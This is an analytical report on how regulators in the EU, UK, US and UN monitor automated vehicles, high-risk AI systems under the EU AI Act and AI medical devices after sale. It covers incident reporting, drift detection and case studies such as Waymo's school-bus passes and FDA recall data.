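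*UN R157* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal under which the manufacturer would report to the authority that granted the approval. That authority would have 14 days to upload the report, in English, to a secure database called DETA, but the manufacturer would still have no deadline for reporting. Sharing the reports matters because an approval from one country is valid in many others, so a car can crash in a country whose authority never examined it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK and Germany proposed new wording in September on the continued compliance of safety management systems, to match the UN rules for driver assistance.

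### What the EU requires for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route or in a car park. It distinguishes in-service monitoring from in-service reporting, in which the manufacturer passes information to the authorities.

A critical occurrence is a collision with the system engaged that injures someone badly enough to need medical help, sets off an airbag, or causes damage above "a certain threshold", for which the text gives no figure. The manufacturer must notify the authorities and the Commission of these without delay. It has a month to report three other kinds of event:

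- the system operated outside its ODD;
- the system failed to bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it needed to;
- the manufacturer changed the system to fix a serious safety problem that it had newly discovered.

The yearly report also covers cyberattacks, misuse by passengers, maintenance problems and interventions by remote operators. The manufacturer gives totals per hour of operation or per kilometre, and must show that performance in the field is consistent with the performance assessed before the vehicle went on sale. No other rule in the table uses the approval evidence so directly as the benchmark for later performance. But the manufacturer does not have to set target values and alarm thresholds in advance, which EASA's objective SA-03 would require.

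Small fleets make this comparison difficult. If 100 shuttles each drive 30,000 km a year, and the approval evidence suggested one critical occurrence per million kilometres, the expected number is three a year. If the report lists six, the rate may have doubled, but six or more would also occur by chance in about 8% of years if the rate had not changed. The authority can ask for the data behind the totals, and the manufacturer has to disclose any processing it did on that data beforehand.

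The company needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its safety management system, the procedures it uses to control safety over the vehicle's life. The authority's main sanction is to withdraw this certificate, which it must do if it finds major failings that the company does not address immediately. The authority may then withdraw the vehicle's approval too.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) did not change these reporting duties, but it began to allow larger fleets. Since 2022, manufacturers had been limited to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. The European Commission is lifting that limit first for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The amendment also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD) while the system is in use. For example, someone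 must consider the effect on the cars before a garage owner repaints the bays or moves a ramp.

### The new UN regulation is not yet in force

UN Regulation No. 185 would extend approval to automated driving systems in general. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. The regulation is adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object within six months of that notice, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives the number of countries as 62, so 13 objections would block the regulation. More than half of the 62 took part in the June vote, and all of those voted in favour.

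Monitoring has a larger role in the draft UNECE rules on automated driving than in older rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. Manufacturers must monitor performance continuously (UN News, 2026) and report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. How strict this is will depend partly on the guidance. One proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but let them close a case without taking every corrective action they identified. That is reasonable for trivial faults, but it leaves a lot to the manufacturer's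 judgement.

The US, Canada and China backed an identical text under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals. The US vote alone does not give the country an approval system. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft, including on how the US position could relate to later domestic rules.

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

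NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order on crash reporting covers fully automated systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The EU definition requires the system to be engaged at the time of the collision, so it could exclude a crash in which the system switched off a second earlier.

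The 2025 amendment gives companies five days to file a single report on a serious crash. Previously, they had one day to report the crash and ten to update the report. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. Companies report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. NHTSA publishes much of the data, whereas the EU's yearly reports go to authorities.

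Under US recall law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and then fix the defect free of charge. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. For an automated vehicle, a recall often means a software update sent over a mobile network, which the manufacturer may have installed before filing the paperwork.

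### The UK's monitoring duty

The UK Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires ministers to assess how authorised vehicles perform against published safety principles and to report the results every year. These principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. Inspectors will be able to investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, much as air accident investigators do.

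These powers are strong as written. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and exactly what companies must report depends on regulations made under the Act.

### Indicators that can prove a claim false

Crash counts alone do not show which part of the original safety evidence was wrong. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, addresses this with safety performance indicators. The developer writes a safety case, a set of claims backed by evidence. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim. If field data crosses the threshold, that claim is false and the developer has to repair the argument, the vehicle or both. An ordinary metric, such as hard braking per 1,000 km, may have no defined unacceptable level.

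US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Suppose a safety case for a robotaxi contains three claims, with invented figures:

1. The robotaxi hits a child in at most 1 in a billion encounters with a stopped bus.
2. It fails to stop in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters.
3. When it fails to stop, it hits a child in at most 1 in 10,000 cases.

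Multiplying the values in the second and third claims gives the value in the first. The indicator for the second claim is the number of times vehicles illegally pass a stopped school bus. If 3,000 vehicles each meet one stopped bus per school day, the fleet has 180,000 encounters in 60 school days and, if the claim holds, should make at most 1.8 illegal passes on average. With an average of 1.8, an alarm set at six passes would go off by chance in about 1% of such periods.

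Now suppose the fleet makes 12 such passes. If the second claim were true, the chance of that many would be less than one in a million. The best estimate of the failure rate becomes 1 in 15,000, and the estimated risk to children is nearly seven times what the safety case allowed. No child has been hurt, and finding the problem by waiting for an injury would have taken far longer. Twelve passes without an injury are far too few to test the third claim, which concerns a rate of 1 in 10,000.

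A robotaxi that does not recognise a school bus will not log an encounter with one, so the indicator could miss these failures if it relies only on the vehicle's own records. The count needs another source, such as cameras on the buses.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that can occur even when nothing has broken, for example because low sun blinds a camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Its operation phase consists largely of monitoring vehicles in use for hazardous scenarios that nobody had foreseen, assessing the risk and correcting it. UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation require assessors to know the earlier version of the standard.

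In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes. Minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Nobody was hurt. Waymo finished updating the fleet's software by 12 January 2024 and filed a recall for 444 vehicles in February. An absence of similar crashes after the update would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because vehicles are rarely towed at such an angle.

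### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Encounters with school buses are common enough to provide clearer evidence. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off. Someone filmed it, local news showed the video, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, told Waymo in November that the company's robotaxis had illegally passed the buses 19 times since the school year began in August. In one case a child who had just crossed in front of the robotaxi was still in the road. At least five of the passes came after Waymo had told the district about a software update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets around schools while buses were running, but the company refused.

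Waymo filed a recall in December for 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. The company said all of them had received corrected software by 17 November. The correction did not fully fix the problem, as Austin's cameras recorded further illegal passes after that date. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own inquiry.

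No robotaxi hit a child or a bus in these incidents, so the Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report any of them. NHTSA learned of the problem from a bystander's video, and a school district's traffic cameras showed that the first fix had failed. In the EU, Waymo's decision to change the software would probably have started the one-month deadline if the company accepted that the problem posed an unreasonable risk. Neither system would have guaranteed a prompt report of the first illegal pass.

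### Are crash reports without mileage any use?

Critics of the US data point out that the reports give the number of crashes but not the distance driven. A company that reports 100 crashes has half the crash rate of one that reports 10 if its vehicles drove twenty times as far. NHTSA warns against using the data to compare companies, partly for this reason and partly because some vehicles send crash data automatically, while for others the company relies on customer complaints. The data also often lack context, because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash as confidential business information.

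NHTSA collects crash reports to find defects, which doesn't require a crash rate. Two robotaxis hitting the same pickup within minutes was enough to reveal one. The reports lack the mileage needed to calculate a rate, but it is available elsewhere for some fleets. Waymo publishes its own mileage, and researchers can match it to the crash reports.

Crash reports without mileage can hide a gradual decline in safety. If a fleet doubles in size and its crashes triple, each report may look ordinary, and the 50% rise in the crash rate shows up only when crashes are compared with mileage. This is a practical problem because private robotaxi fleets in China and the US more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to an estimate cited by The Korea Herald. Voluntary publication of mileage is not enough, since companies with poor figures have the least reason to publish. The EU totals are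 reported with mileage or hours, but they can also hide a decline because they average over a whole year and every place where the vehicle type operates. Requiring every company to file its monthly mileage by city and software version would cost little.

Mileage would not have exposed the school bus problem, because detecting it required counting encounters with stopped buses and recording events that did not end in a crash.

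The accuracy of reports also depends on the honesty of the company that writes them. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled 950 vehicles that November and in 2024 agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. California's vehicle regulator had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the crash. NHTSA could not do the same because it had never issued a permit.

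## What must be monitored after sale under the EU AI Act?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets the same monitoring duties for systems as different as software that ranks job applicants and safety components in lifts. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems and rewrote some of the monitoring rules. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

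The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer or a water company, uses the system in its work.

### Which systems are high-risk?

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment before sale, or if it is itself such a product. The relevant product laws, listed in Annex I of the Act, cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recognising faces, keeping water and electricity supplies safe, marking exams, hiring, credit scoring or policing. A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons and register the system.

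The Omnibus changed what counts as a safety component, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not qualify. The definition would therefore cover a model that decides when a lift's doors may open, but not one that only shortens the wait.

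### The duties, article by article

| Article | Who acts | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and warn the provider of problems |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan |
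| 20 | Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that no longer complies |
| 73 | Provider | Report and investigate serious incidents |
| 79 | National authority | Evaluate a system that presents a risk and order corrective action |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer follow the system's operation. The Act specifies what the logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Those logs must include the times of use, the database, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked the result. They need not include images that should have produced a match but did not, so the minimum log would help an analyst count false matches but not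 missed ones.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its lifetime, collecting and analysing data that show whether it still meets the Act's technical requirements. These include accuracy, and Article 15 obliges the provider to state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The stated level can serve as a benchmark, although each provider sets its own. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, mentions systems that keep learning after sale as a particular concern, but the monitoring duty also covers frozen models.

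### From a logged anomaly to a correction

In a hypothetical example, a system for a drinking-water network reads chlorine sensors and closes a valve when it detects the kind of short dip that contamination causes. The provider begins selling it in 2028 and states in the instructions that it misses 5% of contaminations. Six water companies later replace their sensors with a newer type that smooths out short dips.

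At one company, an engineer notices in the log that alarms have fallen from ten a month to three. She is checking because Article 26 requires the company to monitor the system according to its instructions. The water could be cleaner, so she checks the laboratory samples, which serve as ground truth. The laboratory has found three contaminations since the sensors changed, and the system missed one of them. Even if the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of missing at least one of three would be about 14%.

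The company reports the case to the provider. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must also inform the authority and stop using the system, according to the German engineering association VDE's summary of the deployer's duties.

The provider then asks the other five companies for their logs and laboratory results. Together the six companies had 20 contaminations, and the system missed four. If the miss rate were still 5%, four or more misses would occur about 1.6% of the time. The shared change of sensors makes chance an even less likely explanation. One company's data would not have been enough to show that the miss rate had probably risen.

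The system no longer performs as declared, so Article 20 requires the provider to act and to inform its customers. The provider could ask the six companies to refit the old sensors while it trains a new version on data from the new sensors. If the retraining counts as a substantial modification, the new version needs a new assessment.

Nobody has been hurt so far, so Article 73 does not require a report. It would require one if a missed contamination made people seriously ill. A serious incident is one in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of the outcomes in the table. The deadlines come from *Article 73*, a page on the website where the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the Act.

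| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider must report sooner if it establishes that the system caused the harm, or probably did. It may send an incomplete report first. It must investigate without delay, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The provider of the water system should therefore preserve the old model and its logs before it installs a new version.

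The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. It can demand the technical documentation, the training and test data, and the logs that the provider controls. If it finds that the system doesn't comply, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

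The Commission's AI Office replaces the national authority for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. This does not apply to critical infrastructure or Annex I products. The Office's new powers, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include inspecting premises, ordering a company to preserve data, and imposing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

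The power to preserve data is useful because six months is a short time to keep logs. The runway fleet, for example, needed 10 to 11 months to detect a 50% rise in errors. If the water company notices the fall in alarms eight months after it changed the sensors, and has kept only six months of logs, it has no logs from the old sensors to compare with the new ones. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an authority could insist on more than six months, but the Act gives no method for working out the right period.

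### When do the duties begin?

Articles 12, 19, 20 and 26 belong to Chapter III of the Act. The Omnibus moved the start of the duties in these articles to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Articles 72 and 73 belong to Chapter IX, which kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, concludes that monitoring and reporting are already compulsory for some Annex I products.

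A provider that sells a system in October 2026 that Chapter III would class as high-risk probably has no duty to monitor it under Article 72, although the Act's application dates alone suggest that it does. The Chapter III rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Article 111 also exempts systems sold before Chapter III applies to them, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

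According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the exemption also covers units sold after the deadline if at least one unit of the same type and model was sold before it and the design stays the same. A hiring model first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without post-market monitoring under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

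The exemption suits machine learning poorly, because a frozen model can become less accurate without any change in its design. It may even discourage improvement. If retraining a model counts as a significant change in its design, a provider that corrects a drifting model takes on all the duties of the Act, which it could avoid by leaving the model alone.

### The template, the guidance and the standards

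Article 72(3) of the Act, in the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page, originally required the Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a binding template for providers' monitoring plans and a list of what the plans must include. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first Chapter III duties begin. According to the preamble, this template is voluntary.

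Providers of medical devices and other products with their own monitoring rules may add the AI duties to their existing plans. Article 72(4), as activeMind.legal's *Article 72* reproduces it, still describes these providers as "using the template", so the template's status in those cases is slightly unclear.

The guidance on serious incidents is also late. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (*European Commission publishes draft guidance*), comments closed on 7 November and the final version was expected to apply from August 2026. The draft appears to be the latest public version. A list on IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments, included this guidance as work in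 progress, along with guidelines on post-market monitoring and substantial modification.

Harmonised standards are the third missing piece. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Delays to these standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission originally proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law has fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The standards that providers are waiting for include the European standard on AI logs, which is still a draft.

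### Why aircraft and cars follow their own law

Article 72 would not apply to the runway detector or to a lane-keeping system. Section B of Annex I lists sectors, including civil aviation and type-approved vehicles, that already had their own EU approval systems. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in these sectors from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 12, 19, 26, 72 and 73. The provisions that still apply are mostly instructions for future sector rules.

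For aviation, Article 108 requires the Commission to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this requirement to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation. According to the preamble, this indirect route is meant to respect the technical features of aviation and leave its existing authorities and approval procedures alone. Similar articles cover vehicle type approval. All of these provisions have applied since 27 July 2026.

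Section 2 covers logging and accuracy, but the deployer's duties and Articles 72 and 73 are in other parts of the Act. Aviation law therefore has to take account of the Act's logging requirements but not its monitoring plan. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking that produced NPA 2025-07, has the same scope. It refers to Section 2 and lists the regulations on initial and continuing airworthiness among those EASA intends to amend.

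The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. But the Omnibus also required the Commission to write the substance of Articles 19, 72 and 73 into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The equivalent text for aviation contains no such requirement, though lawmakers could have included one.

The legal gap for aircraft and cars matters less in practice than it might seem, because their own rules are stricter in some respects. Part 21 gives an aircraft manufacturer 72 hours to report a possible unsafe condition, while the Act allows up to 15 days for most serious incidents. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles require a yearly comparison between field performance and the approval evidence, which is more specific than anything in Article 72.

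### Does the Act leave too much open?

Article 72 does not name a metric for drift, a threshold for action or a rule for sampling cases. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide from appliedAI Institute, treats drift detection as a way to carry out the monitoring that Article 12 logs are supposed to support. This reading is sensible, but a provider could argue that it complies without running a statistical test.

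The European Union defends this flexibility on the grounds that it lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. A better argument is that the systems themselves vary. The water company gets ground truth from a laboratory within days, so a threshold on missed contaminations makes sense. An employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so it cannot calculate the equivalent error rate for a hiring model. A rule that required people to check 1% of decisions would mean 10,000 checks a year for a system that makes a million decisions and two for one that makes 200. Detailed rules could also lock in methods that researchers are still improving.

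Critics can still object that Article 72 does not stop a provider from choosing its metric and threshold after it has seen the results. An authority investigating the provider would then have little to judge it against except the accuracy stated in the instructions. Fixing these choices in advance, as under EASA's objective SA-03, would also suit the AI Act, because the monitoring plan is already part of the technical documentation prepared before sale. The Commission could include fields for the metric and threshold in its 2027 template.

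Access to data is harder to fix with a template. Article 72, as worded on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page, refers to data "which may be provided by deployers", and the word "may" creates no duty to provide it. Article 26 obliges deployers to report risks and serious incidents, but not to send the provider their logs or the outcomes of ordinary cases, which the provider needs to calculate an error rate. If the other five water companies had refused to share their results, the provider would have known of one miss in three contaminations and had no good reason to suspect the sensors.

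Even willing deployers may have little to send. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping rules, but many cannot prove that those rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

Some deployers have weaker duties. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* shows that banks and other financial institutions meet the duty to monitor by complying with financial governance rules.

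A provider can require access to data in its sales contract, but customers may refuse if it has many competitors. Article 25 of the Act already requires a company that supplies a model or another component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. A similar rule requiring deployers to share only logs and known outcomes for a random sample of cases would let providers estimate an error rate without asking for every customer's complete records.

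## What has monitoring of AI medical devices found?

Medicine has more approved machine learning products than aviation or road transport, so it offers the best evidence of how monitoring works in practice. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) counted the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

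Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this procedure does not require prospective testing on people. Monitoring after clearance is therefore the first chance to see how many of these devices perform with patients.

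### How a problem reaches the regulator

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They have 30 days to report, or five if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. Recalls are a separate step, and the manufacturer usually starts them itself. In a recall, the manufacturer may withdraw the device or correct it where it is, for example by installing new software.

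The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to follow a written post-market surveillance plan and report serious incidents to national authorities. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This comes closer to a test for drift, but manufacturers can count only the incidents that someone notices.

When manufacturers correct a device in Europe, they send users a field safety notice, which national regulators publish. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched regulators' websites in 18 European countries for notices about 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found 179 separate notices, which covered 39 of the devices.

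### Two products, most of the reports

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 adverse-event reports. That is just over one report per device, but most of the reports involved two products. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app for 275, together 63% of the total. In the article's table, the top four product types account for 82% of reports, which is inconsistent with its statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98%.

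Neither product resembles the image-reading software that makes up most of the FDA's list. The two products may lead the count because their users can find out when an answer is wrong. A laboratory can identify a microbe by another method, and a person with diabetes can repeat a test with a different meter. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and they warn against treating the counts as a measure of quality.

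Manufacturers classed 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Nothing in either death report suggested that the device was involved. One injury report concerned a false negative from a heart analysis, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Some of the glucose meter reports involved user errors, such as using expired test strips.

All 943 reports also lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, 22% of reports lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation. Without locations, nobody can tell whether a device's errors cluster in one hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

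### Recalls come early

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events. Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of the device's clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

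Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may contribute. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more users could discover a fault. The analysis did not adjust for how widely each device was used.

The timing of the recalls suggests that they were mostly not responses to drift. After one year, 96.6% of devices had avoided a recall, after three years 93.5%, and after five years 91.8%. The yearly chance of a first recall therefore fell:

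- 3.4% in the first year;
- about 1.6% a year in the second and third;
- about 0.9% a year in the fourth and fifth.

If drift caused many recalls, the chance of a recall would be more likely to rise than fall with age, because an older frozen model has had longer to go out of date. The falling rate fits faults that were present when the device went on sale. It does not show that older models still perform well, because the study excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and such an update is a likely way to correct drift.

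Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices among their 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. A recall count reveals little about a device's machine learning component, because the problems recorded for recalled devices include electrical faults and packaging. Manufacturers had recalled 29 of the 239 products that combine software with equipment (12.1%), compared with 14 of the 664 software-only products (2.1%), so two-thirds of the recalled products included hardware.

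Both studies found more recalls among devices with little clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. Ren and colleagues reported recall rates of 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After they adjusted for other device features, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

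### Why drift rarely produces a report

Suppose a hospital uses software that marks possible tumours on lung scans, and the software finds 90% of them when first installed. Two years later, after the hospital changes scanners, it finds 80%. If the hospital sees 500 tumours a year, the software now misses 100 of them a year instead of 50.

Probably no one will report this. The radiologist reads the same scans and finds most of the tumours the software missed, so those patients come to no harm. If both miss one, the patient may learn of the cancer a year or more later. Doctors who then look back at the old scan are likely to ask why the radiologist missed it. Even a doctor who suspects the software can't point to a malfunction, because a product that finds 90% of tumours is expected to miss one in ten.

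Babic and colleagues make the same point about software that predicts probabilities. If a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it has not necessarily failed, since one in five patients given that figure should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. That error is visible only across the group, but each adverse-event report describes one case.

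A change in the mix of patients is not an adverse event, so the US adverse event database has no way to record it. The database also doesn't include how many times each device was used, so failure rates can't be calculated from it. A hospital that never measured the software's performance at installation may have no baseline of its own. Some problems go unrecorded because doctors stop paying attention to an unhelpful device and see no reason to report it.

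Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in training data or in the conditions of use. This would create a record of known changes, which the present system lacks. They acknowledge that the record would not include changes the manufacturer is unaware of. It also would not show whether accuracy fell.

### What a hospital can measure for itself

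Hospitals hold much of the information that is missing from the reports. Nurses' complaints exposed Michigan's excess of sepsis alerts, but complaints reveal a change only when it is large enough to annoy people. A routine monitoring programme would count errors instead.

Consider a hypothetical hospital that uses software to detect bleeding on 10,000 head scans a year, of which 800 show a bleed. The software finds 95% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. A radiologist reads every scan anyway, so the written report can serve as ground truth. In a normal year the software and the radiologist disagree on

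800 × 0.05 + 9,200 × 0.05 = 500 scans.

If another program extracts the radiologist's conclusions from the reports, a doctor needs to check only the disagreements. At five minutes each, that takes about 42 hours a year.

Suppose the software starts to miss 10% of bleeds instead of 5%. Wald's sequential test, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 0.1%, would raise the alarm after about 340 bleeds, or roughly five months. By then the software would have missed about 17 more bleeds than expected. The radiologist would have found them all, so MAUDE would probably contain no report about the extra misses.

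This method cannot count a bleed that both the software and the radiologist missed, and radiologists who see the software's answer before they write their report may repeat its mistakes. To look for such misses, a second radiologist could reread 200 of the scans on which the software and the first radiologist agreed, without seeing the software's answer. This would add about 17 hours of work a year. Small hospitals would also have to pool their results, because a hospital with a tenth as many scans would take more than four years to detect the same decline.

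### What has the FDA done about drift?

In September 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency asked which measures people use, what prompts them to investigate further, how they respond when performance declines and what obstacles they face. It was particularly interested in methods already deployed at scale. The request proposed no rules, and comments closed on 1 December.

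In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper that covers only devices using generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists some of the discussion paper's monitoring ideas, including repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of cases, and watching for declining performance. Reviewing a sample would fill the largest gap in the current system, provided the sample is random.

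The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before clearance in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, a question that FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) leaves open.

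The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The law firm Covington says formal policy may be months or years away, noting that the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its key guidance only years later (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The request and the discussion paper do not change what the manufacturer of the lung software has to report.

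### Do few reports mean few problems?

The simplest explanation for a small number of reports is that the devices mostly work. Clinicians check much of the output, and a large majority of devices have never been recalled. The data that Ren and colleagues collected give this view some support:

| What was on record for the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| US report and European notice | 16 | 8 (50%) |
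| European notice only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| US report only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Of the devices with a report or a notice, 27% had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of devices with neither, so having neither is a mildly good sign. The difference probably overstates how well reports predict problems, because a European notice may announce the same correction as the US recall. The researchers also recorded only whether a report existed, not whether it came before the recall.

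The last row also shows that 22 of the 43 devices with a fault serious enough for a recall had no report and no notice. In some of these cases the manufacturer may have found the fault in its own tests and corrected it before it affected a patient, which is how a good system should work. In others, users may have encountered the fault without reporting it. The table does not show how many cases were of each kind. A device with few reports can also have a serious fault. Babic and colleagues found only two reports for a patient-monitoring platform, but both concerned a failure to send an emergency alert to the right people.

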